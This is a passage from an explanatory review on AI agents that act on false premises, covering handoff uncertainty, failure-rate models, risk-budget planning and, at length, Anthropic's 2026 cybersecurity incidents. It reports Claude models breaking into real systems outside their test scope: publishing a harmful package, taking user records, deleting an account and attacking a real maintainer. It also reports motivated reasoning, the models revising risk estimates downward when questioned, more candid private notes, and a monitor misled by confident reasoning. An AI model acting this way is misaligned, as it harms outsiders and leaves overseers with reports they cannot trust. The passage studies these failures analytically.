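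Two of the paper's examples end in lost files or backups. In one, the user tells an agent at the start not to modify sensitive system files, and the agent later writes and runs a script that deletes one. Wang and colleagues class this as forgetting, because the instruction was still in the text the model was working from. In the other, an agent migrating a database deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data. When the migration fails, it has nothing to restore the data from. Wang and colleagues call this a planning error, but the agent acted as though the transfer was certain to succeed, in which case the order of steps would have been harmless.

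These examples show what can go wrong more than how often it does. The researchers wrote some of them as short scenarios based on patterns that others had reported.

Wang and colleagues also discuss incidents with OpenClaw, an email-based agent system, that Natalie Shapira and colleagues documented in 2026. In one, an attacker posing as an agent's owner contacted it through a new channel. The agent assumed the attacker was the owner and ran privileged commands without verifying this. Messaging the owner through the usual channel would have been a small burden compared with the harm an impostor could do with those commands. The Claude security incidents, covered in the next section, also involved agents that acted on a false premise about their situation.

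### Settling early without being wrong

An agent can also settle on one reading of a task without writing it down. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of this in the model's *hidden states*, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces to represent the text so far. If ten runs on the same question have nearly identical hidden states at the fourth step, the agent may have settled on one way of handling that question.

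Researchers had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining facts from several sources. The agent could search for documents and read them, and it tried each question ten times. For each question, they measured how similar the hidden states were at step 4 and how much the number of steps varied between runs.

The correlation was −0.35, so runs with more similar hidden states tended to vary less in length. Length varied about a quarter as much in the 25% of questions with the most similar hidden states as in the 25% with the least similar. The researchers scanned 55 combinations of step and layer to find this result, but it survived a correction for the number tried. They then found correlations of −0.65 with Qwen-2.5-72B, −0.36 with Phi-3, and −0.83 with Llama on a different set of questions. All three are open models from 2024, much weaker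 than the agents in use at the end of 2026.

The documents that the runs read explain much of this pattern. Runs that find the same documents will have similar hidden states, because the model is processing similar text, and will also tend to behave alike. The overlap in what the runs had read predicted their stability better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text, the hidden states added no detectable predictive power. The pattern also depended on the easy questions, where the correlation was −0.57, compared with −0.02 for hard questions.

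Stability was also a poor guide to whether the agent was right. The average similarity was 0.90 for the 62 questions it usually answered correctly and 0.93 for 21 questions on which it usually gave the same wrong answer. Some of those 21 answers may have been right but worded differently from the reference answers. This comparison scored 23 questions as wrong in all ten runs, but in a later experiment on 100 HotpotQA questions, the same agent's accuracy was 92 percent under a more lenient rule for matching answers.

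In that later experiment, Mehta and Datta inserted an instruction at the third step telling the agent to commit to a reasoning strategy. The number of steps then varied 28 percent less than when they inserted neutral text of the same length. It varied 15 percent less than when they inserted nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was 91 percent with the instruction, 90 percent with the neutral text and 92 percent with neither, so they found no evidence that committing improved the answers.

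None of this shows that the agents settled *too* early. To test that, an experimenter would have to give an agent evidence that should lead it to revise a settled premise, then check whether it does. Mehta and Datta didn't run such a test, and they use "premature" only for cases in which settling prevents a useful revision.

Their measure might still help a designer decide which questions need more runs or a human review. A simple monitor could predict from three partial runs which questions would produce variable behavior. Its average *AUROC* was 0.81, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen variable question above a randomly chosen stable one 81 percent of the time. But if the migration agent mistook a live database for a test copy in the same way on every run, the monitor would not flag the mistake.

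### How a handoff erases doubt

A long task often passes through several components. One model might identify the type of database, a second might plan the migration, and a third might carry it out. A *handoff* occurs each time one step passes its result to a later step or another agent, which builds on it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that handoffs make uncertain decisions look firm, because they usually include the decision but not how close the choice was.

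An agent choosing between three search queries might give them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 of being the right choice, or it might give them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If it always sends the most probable query, the search tool receives the same words in both cases, even though the second choice was nearly a tie.

Shi and colleagues measure what disappears by *entropy*. If the options have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the entropy in bits is

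H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain of one option, and about 1.585 bits when three options are equally likely. The confident choice has an entropy of about 0.33 bits and the near-tie about 1.581. After the handoff, only a single query remains in each case, with an entropy of zero. The next component can try to estimate the risk from the query, but any estimate based on the query alone must be the same for both cases.

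In the migration, a classifier could fill in a field with "test copy" at either 98 or 51 percent confidence. Skipping the backup requires a credence of 0.996, but the planner has no credence to compare with that threshold and may treat the completed field as a fact. Shi and colleagues call this *confidence laundering*. The next component can treat a well-formed command or a fluent answer as correct because it looks ready to use.

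The researchers tested how much doubt a later component could recover. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each HotpotQA question 20 times with the help of a web search. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and labeled a question as uncertain if its answers were spread widely across groups. They then trained programs to predict this label from different kinds of handoff.

| What the next component receives | AUROC | Accuracy |
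|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and information from the model's hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the answer alone reveals little about how unsure the model was. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. In a separate analysis of 600 questions, about 79 percent counted as uncertain under a strict definition. If the main test used similar labels, a program that always predicted "uncertain" would have been about as accurate as one that read the description in words.

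The researchers argue that a single score isn't enough because it combines different kinds of doubt. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user, but if its sources conflict, it should search again, and a score of 0.7 doesn't show which applies. That is a good argument, but the experiment doesn't test it. The label they asked the programs to predict was based on how widely the answers were spread, which is close to a single number. A score that measured this spread accurately would have predicted the label almost perfectly. The poor result for scores may only mean that the score they used was a bad one.

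They propose attaching some of the model's internal information, which they call *latent uncertainty*, to each handoff. In the simplest version, a small program computes a risk score from the hidden states. A richer version adds a few lists of numbers to the next model's input so that it can use information about the earlier uncertainty. The most ambitious version passes part of the first model's internal state directly to the next.

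All of these need access to the first model's internals, which companies often don't provide, and the richer versions also need models that can use each other's internal information. People can't easily read that information, so Shi and colleagues suggest adding a plain summary where somebody has to inspect it. They also report that uncertainty signals made later components less overconfident in every model they tried. Those components must still respond sensibly to the uncertainty, and a later section covers methods for passing it forward and acting on it.

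### Do failures compound at a constant rate?

If an agent has a chance ε of error at each step and never corrects its mistakes, its chance of success should shrink with the number of steps n, as (1 − ε)^n. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that real agents behave roughly like this. He used data from the research organization METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and estimated how long each task takes a person. METR summarizes an agent's ability by its *50 percent time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time.

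Ord's hypothesis is that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the agent's *half-life*, which equals its 50 percent time horizon. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes has about a 1.15 percent chance of failing per minute. It completes half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. To succeed 80 percent of the time, it must stick to tasks of about 19 minutes. For 99 percent, the limit is 52 seconds, and for 99.9 percent it is 5 seconds.

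These predictions were roughly right for the best agent in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. People may be better at correcting mistakes, or the figures may just combine people of different ability.

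Some earlier evidence suggested that agents also depart from a constant failure rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. A constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, which one can write as

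S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. If k is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Here is what these values of k mean for an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks.

| Length of task in human time | Success at a constant failure rate | Success with k = 0.6 |
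|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |

With k at 0.6, the agent does better on long tasks than Ord first thought but worse on short ones. It could reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about 3 seconds, instead of 52 seconds. METR uses a different curve, which fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long as the new analysis does. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability, which much useful work requires, are deeply uncertain.

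Even the claim that the failure rate declines within a task goes beyond the data. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mix of tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same kind of curve. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. As task length increases from 0 to 10 minutes, the success rate falls by 26 percent. From 60 to 70 minutes, it falls by only about 2 percent of its value at 60 minutes, because the agent fails nearly all hard tasks of that length and its remaining successes are mostly on easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

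A false premise at the start could have a similar effect. If an agent misunderstands one task in five from the outset, regardless of length, its success rate is at most 80 percent even on very short tasks. If it otherwise fails at a low, constant rate, its success curve drops early and then flattens. The agent would appear to become more reliable over time, although the early drop came from misunderstandings that were there before its first step.

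Zhao uses repeated runs to separate changes in the failure rate within a task from differences between tasks. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a 30-minute task twice as to complete an equally difficult 60-minute task once. This also holds for a mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. If two successes at 30 minutes are only as likely as one success at 45 minutes, the failure rate rises during the task.

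Zhao finds no evidence of a declining rate in METR's data. In the older of two data releases, the estimates point to a rising rate for the five strongest models, which include o3 and GPT-5. In the newer release, they point to a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao uses only tasks that METR had timed people doing. These results assume that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be on their own.

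Zhao tested that assumption on a controlled problem outside the agent setting. A model received a starting number and two lists. At each step, it had to multiply the current number by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

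Zhao's figures imply that the model got all 48 steps right in no more than about 22 percent of runs. Squaring its 87 percent success rate on the short task would predict 76 percent, and the model fell short of that even on the first half. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did even worse on shared steps when Zhao doubled the length from 48 to 96, with its success rate on the first 48 falling by 31.5 percentage points.

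Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists. That part remained when Zhao supplied the long lists but asked for only the first 24 results, even though the extra length added just 144 *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop. If the same is true of agents' tasks, a designer who measures ε on short tasks and applies (1 − ε)^n to long ones will be too optimistic.

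When Zhao split the problem by giving Qwen3-8B the correct number after step 24 and setting the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate fell back to about the level of a short task. An agent working alone would first have to make sure that its own number at step 24 was right.

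## What did the 2026 Claude security incidents show?

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. In the case that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in a single run and treated almost everything it found on the internet as part of a simulation. Researchers could go back to any point in the transcript, question the model or change what it had just seen, and compare the results. Few other runs show in such detail how a language-model agent holds on to a false premise.

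Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on July 30, 2026. In September, it published a much longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and changed the company's explanation of the first three.

### A run of 1,881 actions

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a secret piece of information, the "flag", on a target computer. The scenarios were fictional. According to its instructions, each model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

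Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30. By action 70 it had decided to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, so that the fictional company would install it. It succeeded at about action 1,400. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and through one of them the model got into a real security company's database.

The model considered that the internet might be real. At action 81 it wrote that a check for bots on PyPI "smells like the REAL internet". It also reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". Then it decided that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic, it gave two reasons. It didn't recognize the authorities that issued the sites' security certificates, although they were genuine. The systems' clocks also showed 2026, which was the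 correct year, but the model took this as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

### What the model said it believed

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was acting on a real system, Anthropic showed the output of each action, in isolation, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly interpreted only three outputs that way, about 1 percent. It treated 72 percent as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27 percent.

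This comparison probably overstates the bias. The researchers asked the copies whether each output looked real, but nobody asked the original model, which was working on a task. The original had also read that it had no internet access, so it had good reason to start confident that the internet was simulated. But that confidence should not have lasted. Suppose it began with a credence of 0.999 in a simulation and saw ten independent signs, each only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Its credence should then have fallen to about 0.49.

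The model avoided this by assuming the simulation was as elaborate as the evidence required. After finding several real internet domains, it called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. If a simulation can contain anything the real internet contains, every observation is about equally likely in a simulation or on the real internet, so nothing counts against the premise that the model is in a simulation. Such a premise is as hard to give up as one with a credence of exactly 1.

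Researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88 percent of its answers that they might. That share fell to around 60 percent at action 170 and about 15 percent by action 250, while signs that the internet was real kept accumulating.

Two later shifts coincided with *compaction*, in which a summary replaces the earlier text of a long run. After the first compaction, at about action 870, the model almost never acknowledged real-world impact, and that was still true when it published the package. After the second, at about action 1,690, the figure rose to about 40 percent and then settled near 30. Anthropic doesn't explain these shifts. Compaction is a kind of handoff from a model to itself, and the first summary may have left out the model's doubts,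 while the second may have left out some of its reasons for dismissing them.

The model's answers also depended on who would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers, but in 27 percent when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't see.

When a researcher asked at action 81 for the probability that the target was real and belonged to outsiders, the model answered 5 percent. The researcher pointed out that it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. The model replied that 5 percent had been a lazy hedge and the real figure was 1 to 2 percent or less.

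By the break-even formula, an agent that sees a 5 percent chance of harming outsiders should continue only if the harm would be less than 19 times as large as the gain from continuing. Attacking real people to win an exercise clearly fails that test. Mythos 5 could have stopped or checked, but instead it lowered its estimate of the chance of harm. It became more sure of its premise when a mistake would be dangerous, whereas the people Gao describes become less sure. Across all cases where it admitted some chance of harm and a researcher asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7 percent of the time.

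### What changed its actions

The researchers tested the model's actions by *resampling*. They edited the transcript just before a decision, let the model continue from there many times, and counted how often it still did the same thing.

Researchers added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, at two points early in the run. At action 67, when the model was about to commit to its plan, the signs raised the share of continuations in which it said its target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it kept acting outside its test environment in about 45 percent of continuations, with or without the signs. Adding them at action 58, when it was still exploring, also had no clear effect on its actions. In one continuation, it wrote that it was looking at either the real index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

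Only an unambiguous statement stopped the model from following its original course of action. When the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

An attack on real people does so much harm that an agent should be nearly certain its target is simulated before it attacks. Mythos 5 instead behaved as if it should continue unless it was nearly certain that the target was real.

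In another experiment, the researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. How well the message worked depended on how recently the model had read it.

| Model's turns since the reminder | Continuations in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The rule hadn't changed after three turns, and the model could still read it. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction, and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. Designers can't assume that a rule given at the start of a long task will still have much influence hundreds of actions later.

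### Opus 4.7 and the company with the right name

After about 1,800 actions against the exercise's fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name. It recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it was part of the exercise, because the names were similar and the company's website was reachable from the exercise network. It then downloaded users' records and deleted an account. The same mistake occurred in three other runs of the exercise.

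When researchers asked, the model answered that the company was real 89 percent of the time and that it had authorization to attack 75 percent of the time. When asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 47 percent to a real company that had an arrangement with the organizers, 27 percent to something built for the exercise, and 25 percent to a real company with no connection to it. On those estimates, continuing made sense only if the harm of attacking an unconnected company was less than about three times the benefit of continuing in the other cases.

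When the researchers replayed key moments, the model's reasoning questioned, unprompted, who owned the system or whether the model had permission in only 1.5 percent of runs. But when they asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorization did not cover such a system.

Evidence about whether access was permitted changed the model's behavior. A record showing that the business was years old made little difference, since the model already thought the company was real. It acted against the site in 67 percent of continuations with the record, versus 69 percent without it. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those continuations the model only read data. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero.

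### The research model that checked

The third incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. The model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while searching for it. Unlike Mythos 5, it tested whether this internet was real. It used about 50,000 tokens on the question and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica.

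Some of the evidence did suggest a simulated internet, such as replies that came back implausibly fast. But when a separate copy of the model assessed the evidence one piece at a time, it judged 66 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real internet. The original had counted 31 percent as signs of a real one and 38 percent as signs of a simulated one, and had called most of the rest ambiguous. In replays of the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time. A check that an agent designs and interprets itself is imperfect, and it is even less reliable if the agent favors the answer that lets it continue.

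The model then broke into an outside system. At action 1,238, it recognized a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better. But in later replays from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

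The model behaved much better when it could give up. The researchers added a command for ending a task that had become impossible, and promised no penalty for using it with a valid reason. The model then abandoned the task every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort after it accidentally made its target unreachable, but the command failed because of another configuration mistake. The model tried to abort seven more times, and also broke into an outsider's machine that it took to be part of the exercise. An agent that can't quit can keep working only if it finds another target, so a premise that puts a new target in scope is very convenient.

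### Honest mistake, bias or indifference?

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a false belief. The models had read that they had no internet access, and such exercises often include realistic details, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as simulated. The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the *harness* is the software that runs the model). The results with the unambiguous line support this view, since an agent that sincerely believes it is in a simulation should stop when it learns otherwise.

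A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation. It now says that it should not have used what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Biased reasoning explains more of the evidence than an honest mistake does. An honestly mistaken agent has no reason to admit more in a private note, or to lower its estimate of the danger because someone asked why it was continuing. It also shouldn't admit possible harm less often as evidence grows that the internet is real.

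A third possibility is that the model was indifferent to whether the premise was true. Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 saw signs that the internet was real and noted that its next step would work either way, though none of these steps was harmful. It also never tested its premise systematically, but that doesn't favor indifference, because an agent that was certain of the premise would have no reason to test it either. The edited transcripts are more informative. The explicit statement stopped the original plan, which complete indifference can't explain, but strong hints changed only what the model said and not what it did, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake. The best fit is a mixture, in which the truth of the premise mattered only when the evidence left no room for a more convenient reading.

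Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them the tool's output described something real. The model may have had doubts it didn't write down. But the tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive.

Stronger evidence comes from a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it attacked a software project's maintainer, a real person whom it called a "persona".

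Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this attack in a simulated setting. They added facts to the summary from which the model resumed its work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four such edits, when asked directly, the model usually said that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people.

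The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though a human programmer could easily have such a file. All of the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas if the mistakes had been merely careless, some would have supported the opposite conclusion.

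These results also raise doubt about how much the premise influenced the models' behavior. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, "this is a simulation" may have been mainly an answer the model gave when the question came up, rather than a premise it planned from. If so, correcting the premise won't reliably correct the behavior.

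The incidents are a reason to give an agent rules that don't depend on its view of the situation. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether or not there is a connection, but if the model is given the premise that it has no access and then finds a working connection, it has to decide what else might be false.

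The premise that the environment was simulated also misled a monitor. Anthropic used another language model to check the Mythos 5 transcript for sabotage and recklessness. It flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. As in the handoffs that Shi and colleagues studied, a conclusion stated with confidence obscured the uncertainty behind it.

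### Newer models and the independent investigation

Anthropic warns that small changes to a question's wording changed the models' answers. It also notes that the edited transcripts already contained harmful behavior, which a model may simply have continued. Other language models graded most of the outputs, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute percentages. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

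Subject to those limits, newer models seem to do better. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from action 67, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23 percent of the time, while Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 85 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so every time. But on the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. In new simulated exercises that had no solution within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1.

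The two newer models did severe harm only after saying that their environment was simulated, and this time they were right, so the exercises can't show how often these models would mistake the real internet for a simulation. The later Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, but they suspect this is partly because it more often considered that it might be in an alignment test. They recommend treating harmful behavior in tests as important evidence of a problem even when the model says it is in a simulation.

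Anthropic found no single cause in its training. Many training tasks are simulations, so its models may lean toward concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. Anthropic also left some relevant exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, which it now calls a mistake. These included impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. A version trained with a broader set of such exercises scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

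METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff. The initial agreement, which Anthropic announced in September, runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR had published no findings by early December 2026. In October, it published a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which concerns the company's August risk report and draws only on that document.

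## How can a planner keep the total risk of a long plan in view?

When a researcher asked Claude Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, the model gave a figure on the spot and lowered it when challenged. Many planning programs instead store a probability for each uncertain fact and update it by a fixed rule after every action and observation. Some also limit the chance that anything in the plan goes wrong.

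### Planning from a belief state

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is the standard model of an agent that must act without seeing the true state of the world. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions* (Khonji and Khalifa, 2023) defines a POMDP by eight parts. For the database migration, these parts might be as follows.

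| Part | In the migration |
|---|---|
| States | The database is a test copy, or it is live |
| Actions | Search for recent orders, ask the owner, make a backup, migrate, wait |
| Observations | The search finds an order dated this morning, or it finds none |
| Transition probabilities | Each night, there is a 1 percent chance that somebody puts a test copy into live use |
| Observation probabilities | The search finds an order in 5 percent of test copies and 90 percent of live databases |
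| Utilities | Hours of work, counted as losses |
| Initial belief state | 0.98 test copy, 0.02 live |
| Horizon | The number of steps the plan covers |

After an action a and an observation o, the agent replaces its belief state b with a new one, b′. Its new credence in each state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × [Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)] / P(o)

The sum covers every state s the world could have been in before. T is the transition probability and O is the observation probability. Dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new credences add up to 1. This is conditionalization with an extra step that accounts for changes in the world since the agent last looked.

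Suppose the agent waits overnight, searches for orders in the morning and finds none.

1. Before the search, its credence that the database is a test copy falls to 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.9702. Its credence that the database is live rises to 0.0298.
2. It multiplies each credence by the probability of finding no order. This gives 0.9702 × 0.95 = 0.9217 for a test copy and 0.0298 × 0.10 = 0.0030 for a live database.
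3. It divides by the total, 0.9247, and gets a credence of 0.9968 in a test copy.

That is just above the 0.996 it needs to skip the backup. If it had found an order, its credence would have fallen to 0.64. If it waits a second night without searching again, its credence drops to 0.987 and it needs the backup. If it had marked the premise as settled after the first search, it would have skipped the backup.

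In principle, the agent can find the best plan by checking every action it could take and every observation that could follow. With five actions and two observations, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by ten, so a ten-step plan has ten billion. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) notes that the general problem is undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case in finite time.

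Sampling-based planners examine only some of the histories. Such a planner represents its belief state as a collection of *particles*, each a guess at the true state. For the database, it might start with 1,000 particles, 980 in which the database is a test copy and 20 in which it is live. To update them, the planner simulates the action on each particle, weights the resulting particle by how well it fits the observation, and draws a new collection in proportion to the weights. To plan, it draws a few possible observations for each action, updates the particles for each observation, and repeats this for later steps.

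In *sparse sampling*, the program draws the same number of observations for every action it considers. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) used it for a simulated robot with nine possible actions and ten sampled observations for each. The second step of a plan can then involve 8,100 belief states. *Monte Carlo tree search* saves work by running most of its simulations on the branches that have done best so far.

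A sampling planner can settle a premise by accident. If a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, there is about a 90 percent chance that it happens in none of 1,000 particles, and the planner then treats the failure as impossible.

### Dividing a risk budget

A belief state represents the agent's uncertainty but doesn't limit the risks it takes. Operators can set that limit with a *risk budget*, the highest probability of failure they will accept for the whole mission, which the planner divides among the steps. A designer could instead attach a large penalty to failure and let the agent maximize expected utility, but Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, object that the penalty is often arbitrary. In their example, the operators of an underwater robot that maps the seafloor would have to weigh a scientific discovery against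 the loss of the robot. They can more easily say what probability of losing it they will accept.

The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' chances of failure, just as the uncertainty of a conjunction is at most the sum of its conjuncts' uncertainties. A planner can therefore keep the total risk of a 100-step plan within 1 percent by allowing each step a 0.01 percent risk, however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the total risk is 0.995 percent, just under the limit. If they all have one cause and happen together, the total is only 0.01 percent, and the planner has been far more careful than necessary. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, expect this method to be only slightly too cautious in most practical problems, because hitting an obstacle at one moment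 doesn't usually mean hitting one at other moments too.

Splitting the risk budget equally can still require more checking than necessary. Suppose 99 of the 100 steps copy tables, with a risk of 0.001 percent each, and the last step wipes the old server, with a risk of 4 percent. Each hour of checking before the wipe halves its risk. With equal shares, the agent must reduce that risk to 0.01 percent, which takes 8.6 hours. But the copying steps use only 0.099 percent of the budget in total. If the wipe gets the remaining 0.901 percent, 2.2 hours of checking are enough. Both plans keep the total risk within 1 percent.

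Ono and Williams's *iterative risk allocation* finds such splits automatically.

1. Give every step an equal share and find the best plan within those shares.
2. For each step that doesn't use its whole share, move the share part of the way down to the risk the step actually takes.
3. Divide the risk this frees among the steps that did use their whole share.
4. Plan again, and repeat until the plan stops improving.

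If the second step moves each share 70 percent of the way, the checking time in the migration falls from 8.6 hours to 2.7 after one round and 2.3 after two. No round can make the plan worse, because the planner takes away only risk that it wasn't using. Ono and Williams compare the result to a good racing driver, who drives close to the wall at a corner, where doing so saves time, and stays well away from it on the straight.

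They tested the method in a simulation that used real seafloor data from Monterey Bay. The robot had to stay as close to the bottom as possible for 20 steps, with at most a 5 percent chance of hitting it. The new method planned an average height of 55.2, compared with 99.3 for an older method, and the robot hit the bottom in 3.7 percent of simulated runs. With the older method it almost never hit the bottom, so nearly all of the allowed risk went unused. A sampling method with 20 particles kept the robot slightly lower, at 51.1, but its failure rate of 8.5 percent broke the limit. Each particle stood for 5 percent of the probability, so the method could measure the risk only very roughly.

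The older method also used a very cautious approximation, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit of an unequal split. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares equal and unequal splits directly, with a risk limit of 3 percent. The equal split left the true risk far below the limit, while iterative allocation brought it very close to the limit.

Ono and Williams prove in *Iterative Risk Allocation* that, for linear systems with normally distributed noise and a suitable cost function, a risk allocation that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Their method is not guaranteed to find it, but over 237 random problems its plans were slightly better on average than those a standard method had reached after 300 rounds.

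A limit on the probability of failure doesn't account for how bad the failure would be. With a budget of 1 percent, the migration agent could skip the backup at a credence of 0.99, although the break-even threshold is 0.996. Ono and colleagues let users set separate budgets for different failures. In their example, the passenger of a small automated aircraft accepts a 1 percent chance of missing a scenic stop or the destination, but only a 0.0001 percent chance of flying into a storm or a no-fly zone.

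### When the plan has no fixed end

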